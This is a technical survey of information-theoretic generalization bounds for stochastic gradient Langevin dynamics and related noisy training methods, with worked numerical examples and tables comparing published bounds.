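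If β = n, more data does not tighten the bound, because the sample size cancels and leaves L√(ηT/8). Bu and colleagues warn about this in a remark on typical uses of SGLD. Lowering β tightens the bound but increases the noise. The table assumes a million weights and keeps the other settings the same. The gradient part of a step has length 0.01 times the gradient norm, so it is at most 0.1.

| β | Length of the noise in one step | Information per step | Steps until the bound is vacuous |
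|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.5 nats | 200,000 |
| 500 | 6.3 | 125 nats | 800 |
| 50,000 | 0.63 | 12,500 nats | 8 |
| 5,000,000 | 0.063 | 1,250,000 nats | 1 |

Even at β = 50,000, where the bound lasts for only eight steps, the noise is more than six times as long as the largest possible gradient step. For convex losses, Pensia and colleagues also bound how far the training loss ends up above its minimum. The noise adds a term of dσ²/(2η) to that bound, which for SGLD equals d/β. In the example this term is 20, whereas a ten-class network that has learned nothing has a cross-entropy loss of about 2.3.

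So β should be well above d for the noise to be harmless and well below n for the gap to be small. In *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025) found that, for linear regression with β in this range, the noise barely affects the training or the population loss. Deep networks usually have more weights than training examples, so no β would meet both conditions. But their losses are not convex, and d/β is only an upper limit on the harm from the noise.

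### Where the bound is loose

A model with one weight lets us separate the reasons the bound is loose. The examples z are drawn from a standard Gaussian, the loss is ½(w − z)², training starts at w = 0, and n, η and β are as above. All the variables are Gaussian, so the mutual information has an exact formula. The last column is the sum of the upper bounds for the individual steps, computed with the actual mean squared gradient instead of L².

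| Steps | Information in the final weight | Information in the whole path | Sum of the ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 nats | 0.20 nats | 0.25 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.35 nats | 2.0 nats | 25 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.35 nats | 4.3 nats | 2,500 nats |

The information in the final weight levels off because the effect of early steps fades. Someone who sees the whole path can average out the noise over all the steps, so the information in the path keeps growing, but only logarithmically. Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates*, observe that using the whole path can make the bound much looser, particularly when the path cannot be reconstructed from its endpoint. However, the bound also covers anything computed from the path, such as an average of the weights.

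The sum of the ceilings grows linearly because the derivation ignores the past at every step and counts the information in each gradient as new. Pensia and colleagues write h(Wₜ | past) = h(Wₜ | Wₜ₋₁), but this equality can fail when the algorithm reuses data, because earlier weights then carry information about the next gradient. The theorem still holds, since it needs only h(Wₜ | past) ≤ h(Wₜ | Wₜ₋₁). In the one-weight model the gradient hardly changes from step to step, so almost everything in the last column is repeated information.

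Noise added at later steps also erases information from earlier ones. *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels* (Wang, Gao and Calmon, 2021) proves that if the weights stay in a bounded region and each example is used only once, every later step multiplies the information about an example by at most a fixed factor below 1. For Gaussian noise the factor is 1 − 2Φ̄(A/2σ), where Φ̄ is the upper tail of the standard Gaussian and A is the diameter of the region plus 2ηL. In the numerical example, with σ = 0.00063 and a region of diameter 1, the factor differs from 1 by less than 10^−195,000, so the bound is far too weak to help.

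Harel and colleagues show more directly that growth with training time can be an artefact of the proof. They study full-batch Langevin training with infinitely small steps and a weight decay that matches the distribution Q of the starting weights. The stationary distribution of such training is the one from which the Gibbs algorithm with reference distribution Q draws its weights. By the data processing inequality, the divergence of the current weights from that distribution never rises during training. Rearranging terms gives, for every time t,

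D(P(Wₜ|S)‖Q) ≤ β·(E[L_S(W₀)] − E[L_S(Wₜ)])

The left side, averaged over datasets, is an upper bound on I(S;Wₜ), so the information is at most β times the drop in training loss. For a ten-class network that starts at a cross-entropy of 2.3, the information therefore can't exceed about 115,000 nats at β = 50,000, however long the network trains and whatever its Lipschitz constant. The Lipschitz sum exceeds this bound at the tenth step. On a few small two-class image datasets and a parity problem, they found values of β for which training error plus their bound on the gap stayed below 0.5, though they call the bounds "still not very tight". The argument doesn't extend easily to ordinary step sizes because it needs an explicit stationary distribution.

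The constant L also loosens the bound, because it must hold for every example and every weight vector, including those that training never reaches. In the one-weight model, L is infinite because the gradient grows without limit as w moves away from the data. L is also infinite for the smallest deep network, f(x) = w₂w₁x, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to w₁ on a misclassified example grows in proportion to w₂.

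Confining the weights makes L finite but rarely small. *DP-SGD Without Clipping* (Béthune, Masséna and colleagues, 2023) bounds the gradient layer by layer. If each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by a factor of up to K > 1, the bound for a network with D layers grows like K^D. With K = 2 and fifty layers, that is about 10^15, and the information bound contains the square of this number. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. The largest gradient that appears during training gives a lower limit on L, and Negrea and colleagues report that even this would be too large for the chart in their comparison of bounds. Many later bounds therefore use the observed gradients instead of L.

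### What the constant can explain

For constant settings, the bound on the information is βηL²T/4. It falls as the noise increases and rises with the total training time ηT, so halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps leaves it unchanged. If the learning rate decays as c/t at fixed β, the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. This fits the idea that short, noisy training leaves less opportunity to memorize. Harel and colleagues stress that noise narrows the gap between training and test error but can also raise the training error, so it may not improve test error.

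The bound cannot explain why the same network generalizes with true labels but not with random ones. Wang and colleagues point out that the Lipschitz constant is the same in both cases, and so are η, β and T if the training recipe is the same. If this recipe lets a ten-class network memorize random labels, the generalization gap is 0.9, so a valid bound must be at least 0.9 for random labels and therefore for true labels too. Such a bound can be small only if the noise is strong enough to prevent the network from memorizing random labels.

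### One training example at a time

Bu and colleagues replaced the information about the whole dataset with the information about each example separately. For the 0-1 loss their bound is

gap ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ √(I(W;Zᵢ)/2)

The proof applies the original bound n times, each time to a dataset of one example. The result is never looser than the original because the average of square roots is at most the square root of the average, and the chain rule gives I(W;Z₁) + … + I(W;Zₙ) ≤ I(S;W) when the examples are independent.

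The new bound can be finite when I(S;W) is infinite. In the earlier example of averaging n Gaussian vectors without added noise, the other examples act as noise for each one, and

I(W;Zᵢ) = (d/2) ln(n/(n − 1))

For d = 1,000 and n = 50,000, this is 0.01 nats. With unit variance and squared loss, the corresponding bound on the gap is about 6.3, while the true gap is 0.04. The bound shrinks as 1/√n and the gap as 1/n.

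For SGLD with one example per step, only the steps that use example i count towards I(W;Zᵢ). With a learning rate of c/t, counting only those steps improves the bound by a factor of order √(ln n). With 50,000 examples and ten passes through the data, the bound falls by only about a quarter. With a constant learning rate it does not fall, because every example has the same sum and averaging the square roots doesn't help. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues add that the advantage also disappears in newer bounds that are linear in the information.

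Full-batch training uses every example at every step, so the same ceiling of 12,500 nats per step applies to each example, and the bound is 79 after the first step. Conditioning on the other n − 1 examples gives a lower ceiling. They are independent of Zᵢ, so conditioning on them cannot reduce the information about it. Once they are known, the only unknown part of the average gradient is the contribution of Zᵢ, which has length at most L/n. The ceiling therefore falls by a factor of n², to 0.000005 nats per step, and the bound in the numerical example becomes vacuous after 400,000 steps instead of eight. Summed over all examples, the new ceiling is 0.25 nats per step for the whole dataset, which is 50,000 times lower than the original.

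Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues describe the same gain for smaller batches as an extra division by the batch size. This division does not remove the dependence on L. If L is 1,000 instead of 10, the 400,000 steps shrink to 40.

### Clipped gradients

Engineers can also enforce a limit on the gradient, as they do in differentially private training, which restricts how much any one training record can affect the distribution of the trained weights. The standard algorithm, DP-SGD, computes a separate gradient for each example in a batch and shortens it to length C if it is longer. It then averages the b clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation zC/b in each coordinate, where z is the noise multiplier. Pensia and colleagues do not require gₜ to be a true gradient, so their theorem applies with L = C to any network trained this way, even one whose loss has an infinite Lipschitz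 constant.

Applied directly, the theorem gives b²/(2z²) nats per step, because η and C cancel. For a batch of 1,000 and z = 1, that is 500,000 nats. Conditioning on the other examples again gives a much tighter bound. One example can shift the average by at most C/b, so each use of it reveals at most 1/(2z²) nats about it. With z = 1, this limit reaches 2 nats per example after four passes through the data, and the bound on the gap becomes vacuous. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 after ten passes requires z ≈ 16. These figures do not account for the random composition of the batches, which hides some of the information.

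*Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) contains a general rule of this kind. Its definition of privacy has two parameters, ξ and ρ, that limit how far changing one record can move the distribution of the output. An algorithm that satisfies this definition reveals at most (ξ + ρ)·m nats about m independent records.

Béthune and colleagues list three drawbacks of clipping besides the noise: the search for a good C, the extra time and memory needed to compute a separate gradient for each example, and a bias in the direction of the average gradient. They avoid clipping by building networks in which no layer can stretch distances. For linear layers without bias terms, the gradient bound then grows only with the square root of the depth, and the program can compute it in advance.

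A privacy guarantee must hold for every data distribution, so, like a Lipschitz constant, it does not depend on the labels. If z ≈ 16 keeps the gap below 0.1 on the true labels, it also does so on random labels. A ten-class network trained on random labels would then get at least 80% of its training examples wrong on average.

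## Replacing the Lipschitz constant with gradient norms and variances

The Lipschitz constant enters the proof of Pensia and colleagues at a single line. With σ² again standing for the noise variance in each weight, the move from Wₜ₋₁ to Wₜ has an expected squared length of exactly

η²·E‖gₜ‖² + dσ²

The proof then replaces E‖gₜ‖², the expected squared length of the gradient, with its largest possible value, L². As Negrea and colleagues point out, it takes only a small change to keep the expectation instead:

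I(S;W) ≤ Σₜ (d/2) ln(1 + η²·E‖gₜ‖²/(dσ²)) ≤ Σₜ η²·E‖gₜ‖²/(2σ²)

For SGLD, step t now adds at most βη/4 times the expected squared gradient norm at that step. The expectation is over datasets, starting weights, batches and noise, so it depends on the data, the architecture and the weights that training visits, whereas L depends on the largest gradient norm anywhere. However, nobody can compute the bound before training, and a single run gives only one sample of each expectation.

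In the running example (n = 50,000, η = 0.01, β = 50,000 and the 0-1 loss), suppose the squared gradient norm averages 1, below the limit of 100. Each step then adds 125 nats, and the bound becomes vacuous after 800 steps instead of eight.

Unlike a bound based on the Lipschitz constant, a bound based on gradient norms can be small for true labels and large for random ones. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss on a training example shrinks as the network assigns more probability to the label it was given. A network that learns a real pattern soon fits most of its examples, but a network trained on random labels has to memorize each one, so its gradients stay large for longer.

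### Changing one example

At fixed settings, the bound above falls as 1/√n. Bounding how much a single training example can change the outcome can give a faster rate of 1/n. If replacing one example changes the expected loss on any test example by at most ε, the generalization gap is at most ε.

Mou, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning*, explain why noise helps here. When noiseless training passes close to a ridge between two valleys of the loss, one changed example can tip it into the other valley. Gaussian noise makes the choice of valley partly random for both datasets, so their outcomes overlap. For one example per step and a loss between 0 and 1, they obtain

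gap ≤ L√(βηT)/n, provided that η ≤ ln 2/(βL²)

With L = 10, the condition allows learning rates up to 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. Any larger step adds 2/n to the bound, because it uses the changed example with probability 1/n and its effect is then unlimited. At η = 0.01 the bound is therefore vacuous after 25,000 steps, which is half a pass through the data. Negrea and colleagues object that this kind of stability fails even for logistic regression with one weight, because it depends heavily on L.

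A second theorem of Mou and colleagues uses a Gaussian reference distribution and the actual gradient norms. It holds with high probability for the given dataset and averages only over the randomness of training, but its generalization bound falls only as 1/√n. If the training loss includes weight decay, a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖², the theorem multiplies the contribution of step t by exp(−λη(T − t)/2), so earlier steps count for less. The bound on the information then stays below about 2β/λ times the squared gradient norm, however long training lasts. In the example, this limit is 200 million nats for a common weight decay of 0.0005, and λ would have to exceed 1 to bring it under 100,000 nats.

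Li, Luo and Qiao (2019), in *On Generalization Error Bounds of Noisy Gradient Methods for Non-Convex Learning*, combined the 1/n rate with actual gradient norms. They compare a training run with an imaginary one in which a blank example with zero gradient takes the place of one real example z. Under full-batch training, if the earlier weights are the same in both runs, the next weights follow two Gaussians of equal width. Their centres are η‖∇ℓ(w,z)‖/n apart, and the KL divergence between them is the square of that distance divided by 2σ². Adding up the steps gives, for the 0-1 loss,

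gap ≤ (1/n)·√(2βη·ΣₜGₜ)

Here Gₜ is the expected average of the squared gradient norms of the individual training examples. It is at least as large as the squared norm of the batch gradient, because individual gradients can cancel in the batch. With Gₜ = 1, the bound becomes vacuous after 2.5 million steps. (Putting actual norms into the per-example bound of Bu and colleagues in the same way would allow 40 million, since its constants are smaller.)

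Small batches make the comparison harder because each possible batch contributes its own Gaussian. The proof then requires η ≤ 1/(100βL²), or 2 × 10⁻⁹ in the example, and makes the bound almost three times larger. To get around this limit, Li and colleagues suggest replacing L with the largest gradient at the current step, clipping gradients, or allowing a learning rate 100 times larger, which makes the bound ten times looser.

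| Bound | Gradient term | Falls with n as | Learning rates allowed in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensia and colleagues, with actual norms | Batch gradient | 1/√n | All |
| Mou and colleagues, first theorem | L | 1/n | Up to 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Mou and colleagues, second theorem | Batch gradient | 1/√n | Up to 1/(2λ) |
| Li and colleagues, full batches | Single-example gradients | 1/n | All |
| Li and colleagues, small batches | Single-example gradients | 1/n | Up to 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

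Without weight decay, all five grow roughly as the square root of the total training time ηT if the gradients keep their size.

### Measurements with true and random labels

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on 10,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, using full batches and replacing a varying share of the labels with random ones. The gap and the bound were both larger when more labels were random, and their curves had similar shapes. With true labels, the gradients became much smaller late in training, so the bound almost stopped growing.

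The experiments support the ranking of true and random labels much better than they support the size of the bound. On the full 60,000 MNIST images with true labels, the bound was below 1, but training was so slow that it was stopped at 90% training accuracy. For small-batch training on 5,000 images, the noise was made a hundred times weaker. The bounds then exceeded 1 and were plotted without numbers on the axis, and the learning rate violated the theorem's condition. Only a run on 250 images with clipped gradients met every condition, and random labels still gave the larger bound there.

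Stronger noise would lower the bound, but Li and colleagues found that it made fitting random labels very slow. In their main experiment, with about 930,000 weights, the noise in each step was already as large as a step along a gradient of norm 190. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) adds that users of SGLD must choose a noise level in advance, although the trade-off between training error and generalization is poorly understood.

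*Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) compares the measured generalization gap under SGLD with the square root of ηβ/n times the squared gradient norm. The experiments use a small synthetic dataset and a range of temperatures, learning rates and sample sizes. The results support the paper's conclusion that gradient norms are a useful indicator of generalization for diffusion models, but they do not show that the bound is tight.

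### Only the unpredictable part of the gradient counts

Squared norms still overcount. Suppose that the first step lowers a certain weight by about the same amount whatever the dataset. That movement makes the gradient longer but reveals nothing about the data. The proof can remove it, because subtracting a known vector from a random one does not change its entropy. Given Wₜ₋₁, the average gradient E[gₜ|Wₜ₋₁] is such a known vector. Subtracting it before applying the Gaussian ceiling leaves the gradient variance

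Vₜ = E‖gₜ − E[gₜ|Wₜ₋₁]‖²

and the bound

I(S;W) ≤ Σₜ η²Vₜ/(2σ²)

Wang and colleagues proved this form for SGLD without assuming a Lipschitz constant. It is never looser than the gradient-norm version, because E‖gₜ‖² equals Vₜ plus the expected squared length of the gradient's predictable part. If nine tenths of the squared norm in the example were predictable, each step would add 12.5 nats and the bound would stay informative for 8,000 steps.

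The average E[gₜ|Wₜ₋₁] is taken over both the choice of batch and all the datasets that could have led to the weights Wₜ₋₁. The variance therefore includes both the spread of batch gradients within one dataset and the spread of the full gradient between datasets. A program can measure the first part during a run, but the second depends on datasets that nobody has. Under full-batch training the first part is zero, so using it as Vₜ would imply that the generalization gap is zero.

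The first step is an exception, because the starting weights do not depend on the data. The full gradient is an average of n independent terms, so V₁ = v/n, where v is the variance of a single example's gradient. One dataset is enough to estimate v. If v = 1, the first full-batch step reveals at most 0.0025 nats. After the first step, the formula no longer holds, because the weights depend on the same examples that produce the gradient.

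An upper bound on Vₜ is easier to get. The conditional average is the prediction of gₜ from Wₜ₋₁ with the smallest expected squared error, so replacing it with any other prediction that uses only Wₜ₋₁ gives a value at least as large as Vₜ. One such prediction is the gradient of the population loss, which held-out data can approximate. The bound then sums the squared differences between the training and population gradients. These differences are large when a network fits chance features of its training set.

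### Using the full covariance

The variance adds up the spread in all d directions, and the Gaussian ceiling then treats the spread as equal in all of them. Dong, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Generalization Ability of Deep Learning Algorithms*, keep the whole covariance matrix of the gradient. If its eigenvalues are v₁, …, v_d, one step adds at most

½ Σᵢ ln(1 + η²vᵢ/σ²)

For a given total variance, the bound is largest when the eigenvalues are equal. In the example η²/σ² = 250, so a total variance of 1 spread evenly over a million directions gives 125 nats. The same variance spread evenly over ten directions gives 16 nats, and a single direction gives 2.8 nats. For a million weights the matrix has a trillion entries, but the bound stays valid if one splits the weights into groups, such as layers, and ignores the covariance between groups. In experiments, the refinement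 made the bounds at least five times tighter.

Dong and colleagues also measured how loose the variance bound remained. They replaced ordinary entropy with a kernelized Rényi entropy, which they computed from a matrix of similarities between samples. If most samples are alike, a few eigenvalues of this matrix dominate and the entropy is low. They trained small networks 100 times on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each time on a random subset of the data. The variance bound was 100 to 1,000 times larger than the true gap, and 10 to 100 times larger than the bound computed from the kernelized information.

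The second comparison needs caution because a matrix built from 100 runs has at most 100 eigenvalues, so its entropy cannot exceed ln 100, or 4.6 nats, apart from a scaling constant. Some of the apparent looseness may come from this ceiling. Dong and colleagues also ignore correction terms they cannot compute, so their kernelized values are approximations with no guarantee.

On a small synthetic regression problem, the estimated information in the current weights peaked early and then declined, while the sum over steps kept growing. They interpret this as the network forgetting some of what it learned earlier as it learns from each new batch.

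### Keeping the sum from growing

For full-batch training with very small steps, a short calculation reveals why the sum of squared norms keeps growing. Following the gradient lowers the training loss at a rate of ‖g‖². The noise raises it, on average, at a rate of tr(H)/β, where tr(H) is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. Over a whole run,

η·Σₜ E‖gₜ‖² ≈ drop in training loss + (η/β)·Σₜ E[tr(Hₜ)]

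For a ten-class network that starts at a cross-entropy of 2.3, the first term is at most 2.3, which corresponds to about 29,000 nats in the example. Without the second term, a squared gradient norm of 1 could last for only 230 steps. Any further growth comes from noise that raises the loss and gradient steps that lower it again.

The simplest remedy is to shrink the steps. *Generalization Bounds for Gradient Methods via Discrete and Continuous Prior* (2022) notes that its sum for SGLD converges if the gradients are bounded and the learning rate falls as 1/t. This works only if the noise stays constant. At fixed β, the noise shrinks with the learning rate, and the sum still grows logarithmically.

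Futami and Fujisawa (2023), in *Time-Independent Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD*, avoid the path altogether. They train on two independent datasets S and S′ and follow the divergence Dₜ between the two distributions of the current weights. Its average over pairs of datasets is an upper bound on I(S;Wₜ). Each step shrinks the old divergence and adds a limited amount:

Dₜ ≤ exp(−η/(4βc))·Dₜ₋₁ + η·(V + c′)

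V limits how much the gradients on the two datasets can differ, and c and c′ are constants that do not depend on the number of steps. The divergence therefore levels off as the number of steps grows, and the resulting bound on the gap is of order √(min(ηT, 1)/n). An earlier time-independent bound by Farghly and Rebeschini contained a factor of 1/√η, which made it useless for very small steps.

The shrinking depends on strong assumptions. The loss must be smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a limited rate as the weights move, and dissipative, meaning that far from the origin it rises steeply enough to pull the weights back. The starting weights must be Gaussian, the learning rate must be small, and β must be above a lower limit. Together, these conditions yield a log-Sobolev inequality, which bounds a divergence by the difference in slope between two log-densities and supplies the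 constant c. They also give the training loss light enough tails that no separate sub-Gaussian assumption is needed. Weight decay can provide the pull towards the origin, but smoothness fails even for the two-weight network f(x) = w₂w₁x, because the second derivative of its squared error with respect to w₁ grows as w₂².

The constants can also be enormous. An earlier time-independent bound by Li and colleagues, for infinitely small steps and a loss between 0 and 1 with weight decay, contains the factor exp(4β), which is e^200,000 in the example. Even at β = 1, with L = 10 and λ = 0.0005, the bound approaches 0.98 as training continues.

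Later work on SGLD has not removed these trade-offs. *Generalization Bounds for Markov Algorithms through Entropy Flow Computations* (2025) lets the updates happen at random times and derives bounds for many noisy algorithms from one formula, but for SGLD it recovers the same orders of magnitude as Mou and colleagues. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) turns to SGD without injected noise. The bound of Harel and colleagues avoids the log-Sobolev constant, and one version of it holds for a given dataset. With probability 1 − δ, the gap, averaged over training noise, is at most

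√((β·E[L_S(W₀)] + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

This is 0.34 at any time during training when β = 5,000, the starting loss is 2.3 and δ = 0.05. It applies to infinitely small steps, while Futami and Fujisawa cover the finite steps a real program takes.

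## Gradient incoherence and forecasts from the rest of the data

The gradient variance excludes any part of a gradient that can be forecast from the current weights, but the best such forecast depends on datasets that nobody has. Negrea and colleagues use the training set itself. They hold out a few training examples at random, forecast every gradient step from the rest, and count only the forecast error. The algorithm still trains on the held-out examples, which are excluded only from the forecast used in the proof.

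### A bound for the held-out examples

Pick k of the n training examples at random, without looking at the data or the weights. On average, the training loss on these k examples equals the training loss on all n, so it is enough to bound the gap for the k examples. Now fix the other n − k examples and the sequence of batches. What remains is a dataset of k examples, and Xu and Raginsky's inequality applies to it. For the 0-1 loss it becomes

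gap ≤ E√(I_k/(2k))

Here I_k is the mutual information between the weights and the k held-out examples, with everything else fixed. The expectation runs over everything else.

Fixing the other examples can raise the information the weights contain about one example. In the earlier example of averaging 50,000 Gaussian vectors without noise, the weights contain only 0.01 nats about any one vector. But someone who knows the other 49,999 can solve for the missing one exactly, so I₁ is infinite. If we add noise as large as the average's sampling error, fixing the others doubles the information, from 0.005 to 0.01 nats.

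The upper bound from a reference distribution Q requires that Q not depend on the data whose information is being bounded. Here those data are only the k held-out examples, so Q can depend on the other n − k in any way. Negrea and colleagues call such a Q a data-dependent prior.

### Forecasting one step

They build Q step by step. Imagine a forecaster who sees the current weights, the n − k other examples and the list of examples in the next batch. The forecaster can compute most of the batch gradient exactly. For each held-out example in the batch, the forecaster substitutes the average gradient over the n − k others. If c of the b examples in the batch are held-out ones, the true gradient and the forecast differ by

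ξₜ = (c/b) · (average gradient of the c held-out examples − average gradient of the n − k others)

This vector, the gradient incoherence, is short when the training examples' gradients point in similar directions. When the batch contains no held-out example, c = 0 and the forecast is perfect, so the step adds nothing to the bound.

Given the current weights, the next weights under SGLD and the forecast follow Gaussians of equal width, with centres η‖ξₜ‖ apart. With a noise variance of 2η/β, the formula for the KL divergence that Li and colleagues used gives

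η²‖ξₜ‖² / (2 · 2η/β) = (βη/4)·‖ξₜ‖²

The chain rule adds up these costs over the path, as before, and the bound becomes

gap ≤ E√((βη/(8k)) · Σₜ E‖ξₜ‖²)

The inner average is over the held-out examples and the training noise. The outer one is over the other examples and the batches.

The bound needs no Lipschitz constant. Because the batches are fixed, each step compares only two Gaussians, so the bound also doesn't need the learning-rate limit in Li and colleagues' small-batch theorem.

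Published versions of this bound use different constants. Negrea and colleagues give the one-step divergence at half its value, which makes their stated bounds too small by a factor of √2. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues restate the result with a constant that is too large by the same factor.

For a single held-out example, Negrea and colleagues also move the inner average outside the square root. This helps when the forecast errors are very uneven. If one example in a hundred has an error of 100 and the rest have an error of 1, the root mean square is about 10 but the plain average is about 2. Moving the average should also introduce a factor of 2, but they omit it because their proof uses the range of a single loss for the difference between two losses. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues prove a version that includes the factor.

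### How many examples to hold out

Holding out more examples has an advantage, since the bound divides by k. It also leaves fewer examples for the forecast and more of the gradient to be forecast. For full-batch training, Negrea and colleagues work out the balance. If v is the variance of a single example's gradient around the training-set average, the squared incoherence averages kv/((n − 1)(n − k)). The k on top cancels the k in the bound, which leaves

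gap ≤ √(βηTv / (8(n − 1)(n − k)))

Now k appears only in n − k, so holding out a single example is best. The table continues the running example (n = 50,000, η = 0.01, β = 50,000 and the 0-1 loss), with v = 1 and 800 full-batch steps.

| Examples held out | Examples left for the forecast | Bound after 800 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49,999 | 0.0045 |
| 25,000 | 25,000 | 0.0063 |
| 49,900 | 100 | 0.10 |
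| 49,999 | 1 | 1.0 |

The bound based on gradient norms also reaches 1 after 800 steps if the squared norm of the full gradient is 1. With one example held out, the new bound takes 40 million steps to reach 1.

Most of that improvement comes from holding out a single example, whose weight in the average gradient is only 1/n. The per-example bounds of the previous two sections already had this advantage. Subtracting the forecast improves the bound further when the examples have similar gradients. If the full gradient has a squared norm of 1, the subtraction lowers the bound by a factor of only √2 when v = 1, but by a factor of about ten when v = 0.01.

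A guarantee for the dataset at hand, rather than for an average dataset, needs many held-out examples. Negrea and colleagues sketch one with a standard PAC-Bayesian inequality. With probability 1 − δ, the population loss exceeds the training loss on the held-out examples, averaged over training noise, by at most

√((D + ln(k/δ)) / (2(k − 1)))

where D is the total divergence between training and forecast. For k = 1 the formula divides by zero. With half the examples held out, D is about 2 nats after 800 steps in the running example, and the guarantee at 95% confidence is 0.017. Ordinary validation would also set aside half the data, but it would have to keep them out of training.

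### Small batches

With one held-out example and batches of size b, only about b in n steps use the example, and each use adds roughly (βη/4)·v/b², which is 0.0125 nats for b = 100 in the running example. During the first pass through the data, the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps, because the average over batch sequences is outside the square root and most sequences have not reached the example yet. After that, it grows as the square root of the number of passes. It is at most 0.08 after one pass and 0.25 after ten, and it becomes vacuous after 160. The gradient-norm bound becomes vacuous before the end of the second pass.

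Very small batches give a much worse bound at the same noise level. With b = 1, a single example determines the whole gradient, and no average over other examples predicts it well. Each use of the held-out example therefore adds 125 nats, and the bound is vacuous after an eighth of a pass.

For small batches, a short calculation shows when forecasting pays. After the first pass, the squared bound improves on the squared gradient-norm bound by a factor of about

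1 + b·‖ḡ‖²/v

where ḡ is the gradient over the whole training set. The forecast removes ḡ, which the examples share, but it cannot remove the noise from sampling the batch. When ḡ has almost vanished late in training, sampling noise is nearly all that remains and the two bounds grow at about the same rate.

### Measurements

Negrea and colleagues trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers on MNIST, and small convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format as MNIST. Batches contained 100 or 200 examples. The inverse temperature rose during training, to 2,000 for the fully connected network and 55,000 for the others. The convolutional networks reached test errors of 2% on MNIST, 11% on Fashion-MNIST and 30% on CIFAR-10, where the training error was 7%.

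In these runs the squared incoherence was 100 to 10,000 times smaller than the squared gradient norm. In a batch of 100, dilution alone accounts for a factor of at least about 100, because the held-out example supplies only a hundredth of the gradient. The bounds themselves differ by a smaller factor, because the gradient-norm bound divides its sum by n and the bound for one held-out example does not.

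They therefore also simulated the bounds themselves, for the convolutional network on MNIST. The incoherence bound was clearly below the gradient-norm bound of Mou and colleagues and stayed below 1 for many more epochs. Both temperature and learning rate affected it:

- With more noise, the bound was lower, and so was the true gap. After five epochs the noisier schedule had a gap of 0.16 percentage points and a training error of 5.2%. The less noisy one had a gap of 0.9 points and a training error of 3.2%.
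- With a smaller learning rate, the bound was lower, but the true gap was not. After six epochs it was 1.1 points for the smaller rate and 1.0 for the larger.

Negrea and colleagues acknowledge that low training error is hard to reach with the settings that make their bound small. They did not test random labels, so their results don't show how well incoherence distinguishes memorizing labels from learning a pattern.

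The bound still requires injected noise. For a given noise variance, each step's term in the sum grows with the square of the learning rate, and it tends to infinity as the noise disappears. Making β a hundred times larger in the running example raises the full-batch bound after 800 steps from 0.0045 to 0.045. The sum also keeps growing as long as the gradients differ, even when later steps only repeat information from earlier ones.

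### Learning from the path

The forecasts so far use the current weights but not the path that led to them. *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information* (Haghifam, Negrea and colleagues, 2020) uses the whole path to avoid counting the same information more than once. Conditional mutual information is the information a trained model gives about which member of each known pair of examples was used in training. The paper's forecaster is given all the training examples except one, and two candidates for that one. A fair coin flip decides which candidate the algorithm trains on, and the forecaster isn't given the result.

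Let ζₜ be the difference between the two candidates' gradients at step t, and let pₜ be the probability that the forecaster assigns to the correct candidate. The forecast is the average of the two gradients, weighted by these probabilities. For full-batch training, it misses the true gradient by (1 − pₜ)‖ζₜ‖/n, so the step costs

(βη/(4n²)) · (1 − pₜ)² · ‖ζₜ‖²

and the gap is at most E√(2 × total cost) for a loss between 0 and 1.

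At the start, p = 1/2. After each step, the forecaster runs a likelihood-ratio test: it calculates how much noise would explain the observed move if the first candidate were in the training set, and how much if the second were. The candidate that requires less noise becomes more probable. A large difference between the gradients adds a lot to the bound at first, but it also lets the forecaster identify the right candidate sooner. Once p is close to 1, further steps add almost nothing, however large the gradients are.

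At even odds, the new bound is √2 times the incoherence bound if the two candidates' gradients differ as much as those of two typical training examples. A step adds less to the new bound than to the incoherence bound only once (1 − p)² has fallen from 1/4 to below 1/8. In the running example, this takes far too long to matter. After 800 full-batch steps, the path distributions for the two candidates are only 0.00008 nats apart, so the test is barely better than chance. The noise would have to be much weaker for the test to distinguish the candidates.

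Haghifam and colleagues used much weaker noise. They trained with full batches on 20,000 examples, or 15,000 for CIFAR-10, for 700 to 2,300 steps, and repeated each experiment 100 times. Under their schedule, β is about 100 million by the end of the CIFAR-10 runs, thousands of times the number of training examples. They compared their bound with the incoherence bound and with the gradient-norm bound of Li and colleagues. All figures are for the end of training and in percentage points, so a bound of 100 or more is vacuous.

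| Data and network | True gap | Gradient norms | Incoherence | Incoherence with the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.55 | 245 | 21 | 17 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.88 | 600 | 68 | 45 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 3.7 | 599 | 83 | 48 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 32.9 | 20,754 | 4,113 | 72 |

Using half of the runs to tune the rule that turns evidence into probabilities lowered the last column to 13, 39, 41 and 63 on the other half. Even the untuned bound is informative in all four experiments, but it ranges from about twice the true gap on CIFAR-10 to about fifty times on MNIST. Both incoherence bounds rank the four experiments correctly, but this is weak evidence because the step counts and noise schedules also differed.

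The test helped least for the convolutional network on MNIST, where it did only slightly better than guessing. Haghifam and colleagues explain that this network treats training and test examples almost alike. On CIFAR-10 the network overfits heavily, and they report that the test's error became very small after about 600 steps, when the bound levelled off.

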